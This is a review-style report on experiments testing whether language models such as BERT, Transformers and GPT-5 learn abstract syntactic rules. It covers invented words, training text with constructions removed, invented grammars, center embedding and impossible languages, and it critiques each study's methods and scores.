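A sentence containing an invented word may still have a familiar structure. Wilson, Petty and Frank (2023), in *How Abstract Is Linguistic Generalization in Large Language Models?*, therefore tested whether models could learn a noun in one structure and use it correctly in another. They used BERT and two similar models, which fill in a hidden word from the words on both sides. Each model learned two invented nouns from twelve sentences like "I sprayed the thax onto the door" and "I sprayed the paint onto the gorx". The test had 78 structures,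 including "Which thax was the gorx sprayed with?" The models preferred the right noun 81–89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

The model could succeed at this without having learned how the structures are related. During training, the numbers representing "thax" became similar to those for mass nouns, the kind that name substances. The model could then treat "thax" like "paint", which had probably already appeared in many of these structures in its training data.

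To rule that out, Wilson and colleagues invented a verb, "blork", and gave it six arbitrary nouns as subjects and six others as objects, so that it resembled no existing verb. All the training sentences were active, as in "The [subject] has always blorked the [object]". An English speaker would expect the same objects to become the subjects of the passive. The table gives the range of accuracy for eight models:

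| Type of test sentence | Example | Accuracy, % |
|---|---|---|
| Active, subject first | The [subject] has blorked the [object]. | 64–80 |
| Active, object first | Which [object] has the [subject] blorked? | 49–65 |
| Passive, subject first | Which [subject] was the [object] blorked by? | 41–54 |
| Passive, object first | The [object] has been blorked by the [subject]. | 21–56 |

"Subject" and "object" refer throughout to the nouns' roles in the active sentence. Seven of the eight models scored below 50% on ordinary passives (last row). They apparently applied the first-noun rule again, treating the noun before the verb as the one who blorks.

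Wilson and colleagues point out a possible justification for the models' errors. Some English verbs, such as "cost", have no normal passive, and the models treated "cost" in much the same way. But even those verbs allow questions like the one in the second row, on which most of the models scored close to chance.

The study has no human scores, only a thought experiment about video game players who learn to "blork" mushrooms. The models it tested are also small and old. If a current model passed the test with "blork", that would still be good evidence that it has a general rule linking actives and passives, because it could not have learned the facts about this verb from pretraining.

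### Removing a construction from the training text

The surest way to know what a model was trained on is to choose all of its training text, as McCoy and colleagues did with their artificial sentences. More recent studies start with ordinary text and remove the sentences that contain a particular construction.

Yang, Bisazza and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument*, applied the method to an old debate about children. Some linguists argue that children hear too few telling examples of certain rules to learn them from experience, and must therefore be born with some knowledge of grammar. Yang and colleagues tested four such rules:

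| Rule | Grammatical | Ungrammatical |
|---|---|---|
| Forming questions | Will the man who the boy did see leave? | Did the man who the boy see will leave? |
| Limits on where a gap can be | Who did he trust after seeing Jack? | Who did he trust Jack after seeing? |
| Reflexive pronouns | The boy said the girl likes herself. | The boy said the girl likes himself. |
| Shortening "want to" | When do you wanna laugh? | Who do you wanna laugh? |

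They assembled training sets of 10, 30 and 50 million words, roughly the range of estimates for what a child hears by the age of five. About three quarters of the text was transcribed speech. They then removed every sentence their filters identified as direct evidence for one of the rules, though "wanna" had no direct examples to remove. In a comparison set of the same size, they put such examples back at their natural rate, about 0.2% of sentences for questions and 0.07% for reflexives.

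On each version they trained small Transformers, networks of an older type, and a simple model that predicts each word from the four before it. They trained each neural network three times from different random starting points. The test had nine subtypes, with 500 minimal pairs generated from templates for each. A model passed an item if it found the grammatical sentence less surprising on average per token. With 50 million words of training text, the percentages were as follows:

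| Rule | Transformer, examples removed | Transformer, examples put back | Five-word model, examples removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forming questions | 53.8 | 54.1 | 56.9 |
| Limits on gaps | 72.2 | 76.2 | 61.4 |
| Reflexive pronouns | 65.1 | 62.1 | 43.1 |
| Shortening "want to" | 84.9 | 75.2 | 74.6 |

Transformers scored significantly above chance on all four rules without direct examples in their training data, even when that data was only 10 million words. Yang and colleagues take this as evidence that transformers learn structural rules from indirect evidence alone.

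That conclusion is too strong for question formation, the rule most relevant to nested clauses. The Transformer scored less than four points above chance, and the five-word model beat it at all three training set sizes. A model that sees only five words at a time can't connect an auxiliary at the start of a sentence with a verb after a relative clause, so it probably relied on local clues, such as the odd sequence "the boy see".

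Removing the direct examples made almost no difference to the question scores, but this doesn't show that the examples were unnecessary, because the Transformer hadn't learned the rule even with them. This kind of experiment is informative only when the model learns the rule from the full text.

The results for gaps and reflexives are more convincing because the Transformer clearly outperformed the five-word model on both. Its score on reflexives also rose from 52.8% to 65.1% as the training text grew, even though the direct examples were missing throughout.

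Results with larger training sets are less encouraging. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, removed four constructions, one at a time, from up to 5.6 billion tokens of text. One involved words like "anymore", which normally need a negative, as in "I'm not playing anymore". A model trained on the full text got 86% of the pairs for this construction right, compared with 54% for one trained without the relevant sentences. At the two largest sizes, accuracy fell to chance or below for three of the four constructions.

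This is compatible with Yang and colleagues' findings, because Sindlinger and colleagues chose constructions that seemed likely to depend on direct examples. Removing the usual sentences with "anymore" from the training data may leave very few examples of the word, so the test may measure vocabulary as much as grammar. Sindlinger and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment in which models learned, apparently from related constructions alone, to accept phrases like "a beautiful five days" after researchers had removed all such phrases from the training data.

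In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), Sindlinger and colleagues tried to identify those helpful sentences. They estimated how much each training sentence supported a model's preference for the grammatical member of a pair, removed the most helpful indirect evidence and trained the model again. They reported that accuracy fell further than when they removed the same number of random sentences. Grammatically similar constructions shared twice as much of this evidence as unrelated ones.

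Of the four approaches, controlled training text gives the strongest evidence about natural grammar, but the parsers used to filter the text make mistakes. Sindlinger and colleagues suspect that their filter missed some examples of the one construction that models still handled after its examples were removed. The models trained this way are also very small. GPT-5.4 scored over 90% on all nine of Yang and colleagues' subtypes, but nobody has trained a version of it with the relevant sentences removed from its training text.

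### Invented rules

A model can't have learned a rule from earlier text if the rule is new. Two studies from 2026 seem to use new rules, but the rules are new in only one of them.

Chen, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *On the Emergence and Test-Time Use of Structural Information*, fine-tuned an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to rewrite sentences according to labelled rules. Given "Transform (A)" and "The teacher graded the exams", the model had to produce "The exams were graded by the teacher". The labels are arbitrary, but most of the ten are for ordinary English rules, such as those for forming passives and questions.

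The data contained 19,100 examples of single rules and 3,881 of two rules in sequence. In one two-rule example, "The baker took the muffin away" becomes a passive and then a question, "Was the muffin taken away by the baker?" The researchers kept some pairs of rules out of training to see whether the model could combine rules it had learned separately. The table gives the results of the more successful fine-tuning method, in percent. A near match shares at least 80% of its words with the reference answer.

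| Task | Exact match | Near match |
|---|---|---|
| One rule | 96.4 | 98.8 |
| Pair of rules from training | 0.0 | 87.0 |
| Pair from training, first step supplied | 82.7 | 84.6 |
| New pair | 0.0 | 45.8 |
| New pair, first step supplied | 4.9 | 9.9 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that the model has limited ability to combine rules. The drop from 82.7% to 4.9% supports this conclusion, but some of the scores look unreliable. The model got no exact matches even on pairs it had trained on, though 87% of its answers were close, which suggests a mismatch in format. Supplying the first step for new pairs also lowered the rate of near matches, although it should have made the task easier.

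Passive questions are common in English, and the model must have encountered a great many of them in training, so this is not a test of new grammar. Only the combination of labels was new. The model's failure suggests that it did not connect the labels with two separate operations, but it is weak evidence about whether the model had learned the resulting sentence structure.

Li, Chen and Yu (2026), in *Diagnosing CFG Interpretation in LLMs*, invented the grammar they tested. Each prompt defined a small programming language for a robot that moves around a grid and picks up objects. The language has loops and conditions, which can be nested inside one another. The researchers replaced the usual keywords with meaningless ones, so "v_takv" might mean "repeat". In the main experiment, programs were nested up to ten levels deep, and models could reason in writing before answering.

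The hardest of three tasks was to translate English instructions into a program. There were 200 problems, and the researchers checked whether each program was valid, whether it left the robot in the right state, and whether its structure matched the instructions exactly. The six best of the ten models scored as follows, in percent:

| Model | Valid program | Right final state | Exact structure |
|---|---|---|---|
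| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 68.5 | 60.0 | 39.5 |
| GPT-5-mini | 65.0 | 60.5 | 6.0 |
| GLM4.7 | 44.5 | 38.5 | 24.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 40.0 | 34.5 | 19.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 38.0 | 16.0 | 10.0 |
| Mimo-V2-flash | 21.5 | 17.5 | 9.0 |

None of the other four models wrote a valid program more than 9.5% of the time. They are from 2025, so current models may do better.

The last two columns should be read with care. A model that simplified "(4 times 0) plus 4" to 4 failed on exact structure, even though the robot would behave the same way. Li, Chen and Yu list such simplifications among the main causes of mismatches, and these simplifications may explain why GPT-5-mini so often reached the right state with the wrong structure. Checking the final state can be too lenient. For example, one of the published programs puts its most deeply nested commands inside a loop that runs zero times, so a mistake in those commands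 would not change the final state.

Depth made the task harder. Mimo-V2-flash produced the exact structure 39% of the time when programs had at most two levels, 9% with ten and 0.5% with twenty. But even with two levels, it wrote valid programs only 42% of the time, so depth was not its only problem.

The paper also argues that models depend on familiar keywords, but the evidence is weak. Mimo-V2-flash wrote 49 valid programs out of 200 with ordinary keywords like "repeat" and 43 with meaningless ones. A difference that small could easily be chance, and the researchers made this comparison with only one model.

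All these results concern a formal language whose nested blocks have explicit markers at both ends. In "The teacher the student the driver hit saw is happy", by contrast, nothing marks where a clause begins or ends. The formal language also has no agreement and no gaps. The invented languages in Petty and colleagues' translation test are closer to natural language, and accuracy on them also fell as sentences got longer.

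Even a perfect score on such a test would not show how a model handles English, because applying a written rule is a different skill from using a grammar learned from examples. A linguist with a grammar book can work through an exercise in a language they don't speak, and most native English speakers use relative clauses correctly but could not state the rule.

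## What a score says about syntactic competence

Linguists think readers know the rule that makes sentences with two center-embedded clauses grammatical, even though readers often misunderstand such sentences. GPT-5 answered almost every question about these sentences correctly in one test, but many linguists doubt that any language model has the rule. Neither judgement follows from the scores alone, because both depend on assumptions about why the answers were right or wrong.

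### From correct answers to a rule

Hardt suggests that GPT-4 is approaching "pure competence" and compares this to physics. Friction makes Newton's laws hard to see in everyday life, so physicists study motion in a vacuum chamber. Similarly, people's limited short-term memory hides a rule that lets clauses nest to any depth, and a model with better memory might reveal it. Hardt still calls the evidence "far from conclusive", because accuracy fell at depth four even with the most helpful prompts. On this view, GPT-4 may have the rule but also have performance limits that are milder than people's.

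But many procedures besides an unlimited rule would give correct answers up to depth four. In *Self-Attention Networks Can Process Bounded Hierarchical Languages*, Yao, Peng and colleagues (2021) studied strings of nested brackets, such as ([ ]). For any depth limit D, they constructed an idealised Transformer with D + 1 layers that recognises correctly nested brackets up to that depth. With five layers, it would be perfect up to depth four, but the construction doesn't guarantee a right answer at depth five. Brackets are easier than clauses because their shapes show which ones can match, but the proof still shows that a perfect score over a limited range of depths doesn't require an unlimited rule.

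In *On the Computational Complexity of Structural Generalization*, Wei (2026) defines structural generalisation so that a system achieves it only if it gives the right result for every expression that a finite set of rules can produce. SLOG stops at depth 12, but nothing in the grammar sets that limit. No finite test can show that a model meets this definition, since a different procedure might give the same answers on every test item.

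Wei also argues that Transformers cannot learn to meet it. The proof uses sentences built from "true", "false", "both … and", "either … or" and "it is not the case that". Working out whether such a sentence is true means evaluating the innermost parts first and moving outward. Under a standard but unproved assumption about computational complexity, a Transformer with a fixed number of layers cannot do this for every depth of nesting. Writing out intermediate steps makes a Transformer more powerful in principle, but Wei cites a proof that, under certain conditions, it still cannot learn a method that works at every length.

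However, the proof is barely relevant to the tests in this report's earlier sections. Wei's definition requires every result to come from one finite set, such as true and false, whereas SLOG's logical forms grow with each added clause. People don't meet the definition either, since nobody can evaluate a sentence with a million nested clauses. If we ignore human memory limits, it is unclear why we shouldn't also ignore the limited number of layers in a Transformer.

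Linguists have only finite evidence about people too. They attribute an unlimited rule to speakers because a few rules that can apply inside their own output are simpler than a list of permitted depths, and because memory limits can explain the errors. A similar argument for a model would need to show how its accuracy changes with depth. Suppose a model applies one rule at every level but gets each clause right only 97% of the time, and an answer counts as correct only if every clause is right. If the slips are independent,

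accuracy at depth d = 0.97ᵈ

If a procedure handles each level of embedding correctly 97% of the time, and its errors are independent, its accuracy will be 94% at depth two, 89% at four, 78% at eight and 69% at twelve. If a procedure has a fixed limit, it will be accurate up to that limit, and then its accuracy will drop sharply. T5's results on center embedding in SLOG look more like the second pattern, although answer length may have contributed. Hardt's test stops at depth four and CenterBench at six, which makes it hard to tell a slow decline from the approach to a limit.

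### From errors to a missing rule

In *Fundamental Principles of Linguistic Structure Are Not Represented by ChatGPT*, Murphy, Leivada and colleagues (2025) gave 26 prompts to OpenAI's o3-mini at its highest reasoning setting. This reasoning model dates from January 2025, and newer models have since replaced it. The model accepted "The doctor the nurse the hospital had hired met John", which has no verb for what the nurse did.

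Another test began with "Dogs dogs dog dog dogs". The verb "dog" means "follow", so the sentence means that dogs followed by other dogs also follow dogs. Murphy and colleagues replaced the word with "glart", which could be a noun for an alien creature or a verb meaning "to please". "Glarts glarts glart glart glarts" is grammatical in the same way, but the model also accepted ungrammatical versions with one or three extra "glarts" at the end. When the researchers asked for an ungrammatical sentence, it wrote an odd but grammatical one. They conclude that the model relies on word statistics and has not mastered grammatical structure.

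The "glarts" errors are the hardest to excuse. An invented word has few familiar associations, so the model has to rely on the structure. The high reasoning setting also let it work through the sentence in writing, which makes its errors harder to excuse than those of a person who misreads a nested sentence at normal speed.

The missing-verb error is weaker evidence because people often accept such sentences too, and linguists do not conclude that those people lack the rule. Murphy and colleagues acknowledge that they have no human scores and only a small sample. In another prompt, the model correctly rejected all 11 ungrammatical sentences but also rejected three of the five grammatical ones. One of those three was "Jimmy expected himself to win Saul", which makes sense only if Saul is a prize, such as a pet or a painting. Many people might reject it too if they were given no such context.

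Murphy and colleagues also asked the model to draw a tree of the doctor sentence in the style of Minimalism, a current theory of grammar, and it failed. Lupyan (2025), in *Large language models have learned to use language*, calls it absurd to count this failure against the model, since a competent five-year-old speaker can't draw such a tree either. Murphy and colleagues concede that the model's difficulty may be with drawing the tree rather than with the syntax.

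Lupyan also reports that, in preliminary tests, models trained only to predict words could write implausible sentences but struggled to write ungrammatical ones. They could separate grammar from meaning after fine-tuning on a small set of instructions and replies that contained no grammaticality judgements. If that result holds up, a model's failure to break a rule on request is poor evidence that it lacks the rule. But the result doesn't explain why o3-mini accepted the extra "glarts".

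Ziv, Lan and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition*, give a reason to treat the same error differently in people and models. People find center embedding harder with each added clause, and the difficulty can change when the innermost subject is a pronoun, whereas an ungrammatical sentence like "John ate apple the" is simply bad. A memory limit explains this difference. Ziv and colleagues see no reason to think that more time or working memory would change how models handle center embedding, so they find no meaningful distinction between competence and performance in current models.

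That claim is wrong for at least some models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered questions about deeply nested sentences much better when it reasoned in writing. Doing better with written steps doesn't mean the model otherwise lacks the method, just as people who can multiply large numbers only on paper still know how to multiply.

Ziv and colleagues also argue that models estimate how likely a sentence is, without a separate notion of whether it is grammatical. The probes described in the methods section weaken this argument because they found a signal of grammaticality that differed from probability, but the signal was too unreliable to refute it.

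### When a performance limit is a fair excuse

In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) define competence as a system's computational capacity to meet a standard under ideal conditions. This definition doesn't mention knowledge or a mind, so it can apply to a model. They describe three things that can hide competence: extra demands in the task, too little computation before the answer, and interference from another process inside the model. For interference, they cite a small network that had learned a general method of addition but kept making mistakes until further training removed the sums it had memorised.

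They also warn against dismissing a method because people don't use it, when the standard should be whether it works on new cases. A table of memorised sums fails on a new sum, while a general method of addition succeeds even if it is unfamiliar. By this standard, copying the positions of nouns from the examples in a prompt is not competence, because it fails when the question concerns another clause. Matching nouns and verbs in a written list could be competence, even though people rarely read that way.

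A defender of a model's competence could excuse any error as a performance problem, so each excuse needs its own evidence. If the notation caused the errors, a simpler notation should remove them. In SLOG, a simpler notation removed most of T5's errors on subjects with a phrase like "on the mat", but few of its errors on deep center embedding. If the errors came from a lack of computation, letting the model write out its reasoning should help.

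Another test would reduce a model's memory. Kallini and Potts (2025), in *Language models as tools for investigating the distinction between possible and impossible natural languages*, note that many models have effectively perfect memory over long sequences of words, and suggest that reducing it might make them more like people. If a model made humanlike errors on nested clauses when its memory was reduced but answered correctly with full memory, that would be good evidence of a performance limit.

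If a model kept failing on sentences with a single nested clause, even with familiar words, a clear task, solved examples and time to reason, that would be strong evidence against competence. The evidence would be stronger if the errors consistently followed another rule, such as matching the verb to the nearest noun, and appeared in both the model's probabilities and its written answers. But a model that had learned the correct rule could still make these errors if another process interfered with it. Researchers could test for this by suppressing that process and checking whether the correct answers appeared.

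### Contrasts as evidence of structure

Linguists cannot observe a speaker's grammar directly, so they infer it from contrasts between the sentences speakers accept and those they reject. Johnsen (2025), in *Grammaticality Judgments in Humans and Language Models*, applies the same reasoning to models. If a model shows the contrasts that led linguists to propose that people represent sentence structure, those contrasts should also count as evidence that the model is sensitive to structure.

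Johnsen had GPT-4 and a large Llama 3 model rate sentences from 80 English and Norwegian sets on a scale of 1 to 5. One construction was the parasitic gap, as in "Which organization did you donate money to because you believed in?" Here "which organization" fills two gaps, after "to" and after "in", and the second is possible only because of the first. Another construction required matching gaps in joined clauses, as in "Which book did John read and Mary review?" GPT-4's judgements matched the expected ones on all the English parasitic gaps and questions with a moved auxiliary. On joined clauses, they matched on 83% in English and 29% in Norwegian.

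The contrasts are less informative than these scores suggest. Johnsen's ungrammatical question is "Had the boy who is crying will go outside?" Moving the wrong auxiliary would have given "Is the boy who crying will go outside?", so the published example doesn't test whether the model knows which auxiliary to move. The answer key for parasitic gaps is also inconsistent. The method description marks "Which organization did you donate money to because you believed in it?" as ungrammatical, but the results correctly treat such sentences as generally acceptable.

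Johnsen avoids attributing human competence to the models, and suggests that they reflect structure already in their training data. Still, anyone who infers structure from a contrast in human judgements needs a reason not to do so when a model makes the same contrast. One good reason would be a simpler explanation that works for the model's answers but not for people's, and templates can help rule out such explanations.

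### Comparing models with people

*Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (Mahowald et al., 2023) distinguishes formal linguistic competence, knowledge of a language's rules and patterns, from functional competence, the ability to understand and use language in the world. It finds that models are surprisingly good at formal competence but uneven at functional competence, so a model can reason badly and still have good grammar.

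According to *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025), formal competence includes sounds, word forms and word meanings as well as syntax. *Heterogeneity in Formal Linguistic Competence of Language Models* (2026) reports that models with high overall BLiMP scores are nearly perfect on some phenomena but well below chance on others. On one set of pairs about reflexive pronouns, accuracy rose early in training and then fell with further training.

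A model can also resemble people in which structures it gets wrong most often. Amouyal and colleagues ranked seven hard structures by accuracy, and in most model families the larger models' rankings were closer to the human ranking. The highest correlation was 0.93, for OpenAI's o4-mini, but this was the best result among many models and was based on only seven structures. Human accuracy on four of the seven was between 28% and 37%, so small changes in the human scores could have altered the ranking.

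They also compared each hard sentence with an easier version. For "The man that the teacher that the student liked called sat", the easier version was "The student liked the teacher that called the man that sat". People did better on the easier one. The weakest models tended to do badly on both versions of a hard structure, and the strongest did well on both. GPT-5 and o3 did no worse on the nested sentence than on the easier one. The human pattern can disappear as models improve, so differing from people is not a sign of weaker syntax. Greater memory is a likely reason. Lappin argues that models can retain content that people have to filter out or forget.

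Comparing the accuracy of people and models is meaningful only if the test conditions are similar. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that people may receive instructions, practice and attention checks while models get none, as in the tests of nested agreement that Lampinen criticised. Amouyal and colleagues came closer to equal practice by giving each participant two practice items and one test sentence, and showing the models four solved examples. But only the models could look back at the sentence.

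Two comparisons would be fairer. One would compare people who read a sentence once, quickly, with models that answer immediately. The other would give people the printed sentence, a pencil and unlimited time, and let the models reason in writing. In both, the people and the models should get the same instructions and examples.

Researchers need to apply the same standard to models and people. *Language Models as Models of Language* describes anthropofabulation, the bias of measuring other systems against an inflated idea of human ability. A researcher shows this bias by demanding near-perfect scores from a model while excusing people's errors as memory lapses.

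### Languages that people could not learn

Even under equal conditions, a model may have learned its grammar in a very different way from people. Ziv and colleagues estimate that a three-billion-parameter Llama model was trained on as much text as a child would hear in about 820,000 years. To compare how people and models learn, researchers invent "impossible" languages, with rules that no known human language has. Chomsky and others have argued that models learn these languages as easily as real ones, and so reveal little about human language.

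In *Scaling Makes It Possible*, Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained models of several sizes on altered versions of about 10 million words of English. They measured perplexity, which is 2 raised to the average surprisal in bits, so a higher value means worse predictions. The table shows how much higher perplexity was on the altered text than on comparable unaltered text, in percent:

| Change to English | GPT-2, 0.1B | Llama 3.2, 3B | Qwen2.5, 0.5B | Qwen2.5, 14B |
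|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words reversed after a random point | 9.9 | 6.9 | 5.5 | 2.9 |
| Marker for verb number placed four words after the verb | 32.9 | 13.2 | 2.2 | 1.2 |
| One fixed reordering for each sentence length | 58.3 | 36.6 | 21.8 | 17.0 |
| Random order | 83.9 | 91.8 | 33.6 | 39.3 |

Jia and colleagues conclude that larger models can master impossible languages because they rely more on meaning and less on syntax. The first two rows partly support this, but size can't be the main cause, because the smallest Qwen model had smaller gaps than a Llama model six times its size. The two families differ in their original training, and both had already learned ordinary English from trillions of tokens. The models may have learned to undo the changes to English, which is easier than learning an impossible language from nothing.

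The measure also makes the moved marker look easy. The rest of the text is ordinary English, so a model could misplace many markers with little effect on its average score.

Bowers and Mitchell (2025), in *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language*, argue that learning even some impossible languages disqualifies language models as models of human learning. They consider failure on shuffled text uninformative, because random order has no rule to learn and a separate order for each sentence length amounts to many languages at once. Kallini and Potts reply that learning is a matter of degree, and that both the successes and the failures can help identify the biases that make languages learnable. *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026) also found that small GPT-2 models did better on natural language than on impossible languages.

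People may not meet the standard set by Bowers and Mitchell either. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026) cites an experiment in which people learned an impossible variant of Italian about as quickly and accurately as the real language. But they may have treated the variant as a puzzle. *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language* (2025) cites evidence that activity in the brain's language networks decreases when people process impossible structures.

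This dispute is about how models learn, so it can't settle whether a trained model has a particular rule of English. A model that could learn reversed English just as easily might still have a complete grammar of ordinary English.

### What each pattern of results supports

A single score fits too many explanations, but the way scores change with depth, wording or examples can exclude some of them:

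| Pattern | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy stays high as depth increases | The model has a method that works at every depth tested. | The method may have a limit further on. It may also be a shortcut, unless the questions cover every clause. |
| Accuracy declines gradually | The model may apply one rule throughout and make occasional slips. | Longer sentences, a lower chance of guessing correctly or a mixture of shortcuts could cause the same decline. |
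| Accuracy collapses just beyond the training examples | The method depends on the depths or lengths seen in training. | The cause may be the depth, the length of the answer or the notation. |
| Accuracy is higher on plausible sentences | The model uses word meanings to choose its answers. | The model may also use structure, so its score on implausible sentences matters more. Differences in wording could explain part of the gain. |
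| Accuracy rises when the prompt contains examples | The score without examples underestimated what the model can do. | The examples may have clarified the task or supplied a pattern to copy. Examples with other depths and questions would help to separate the two. |
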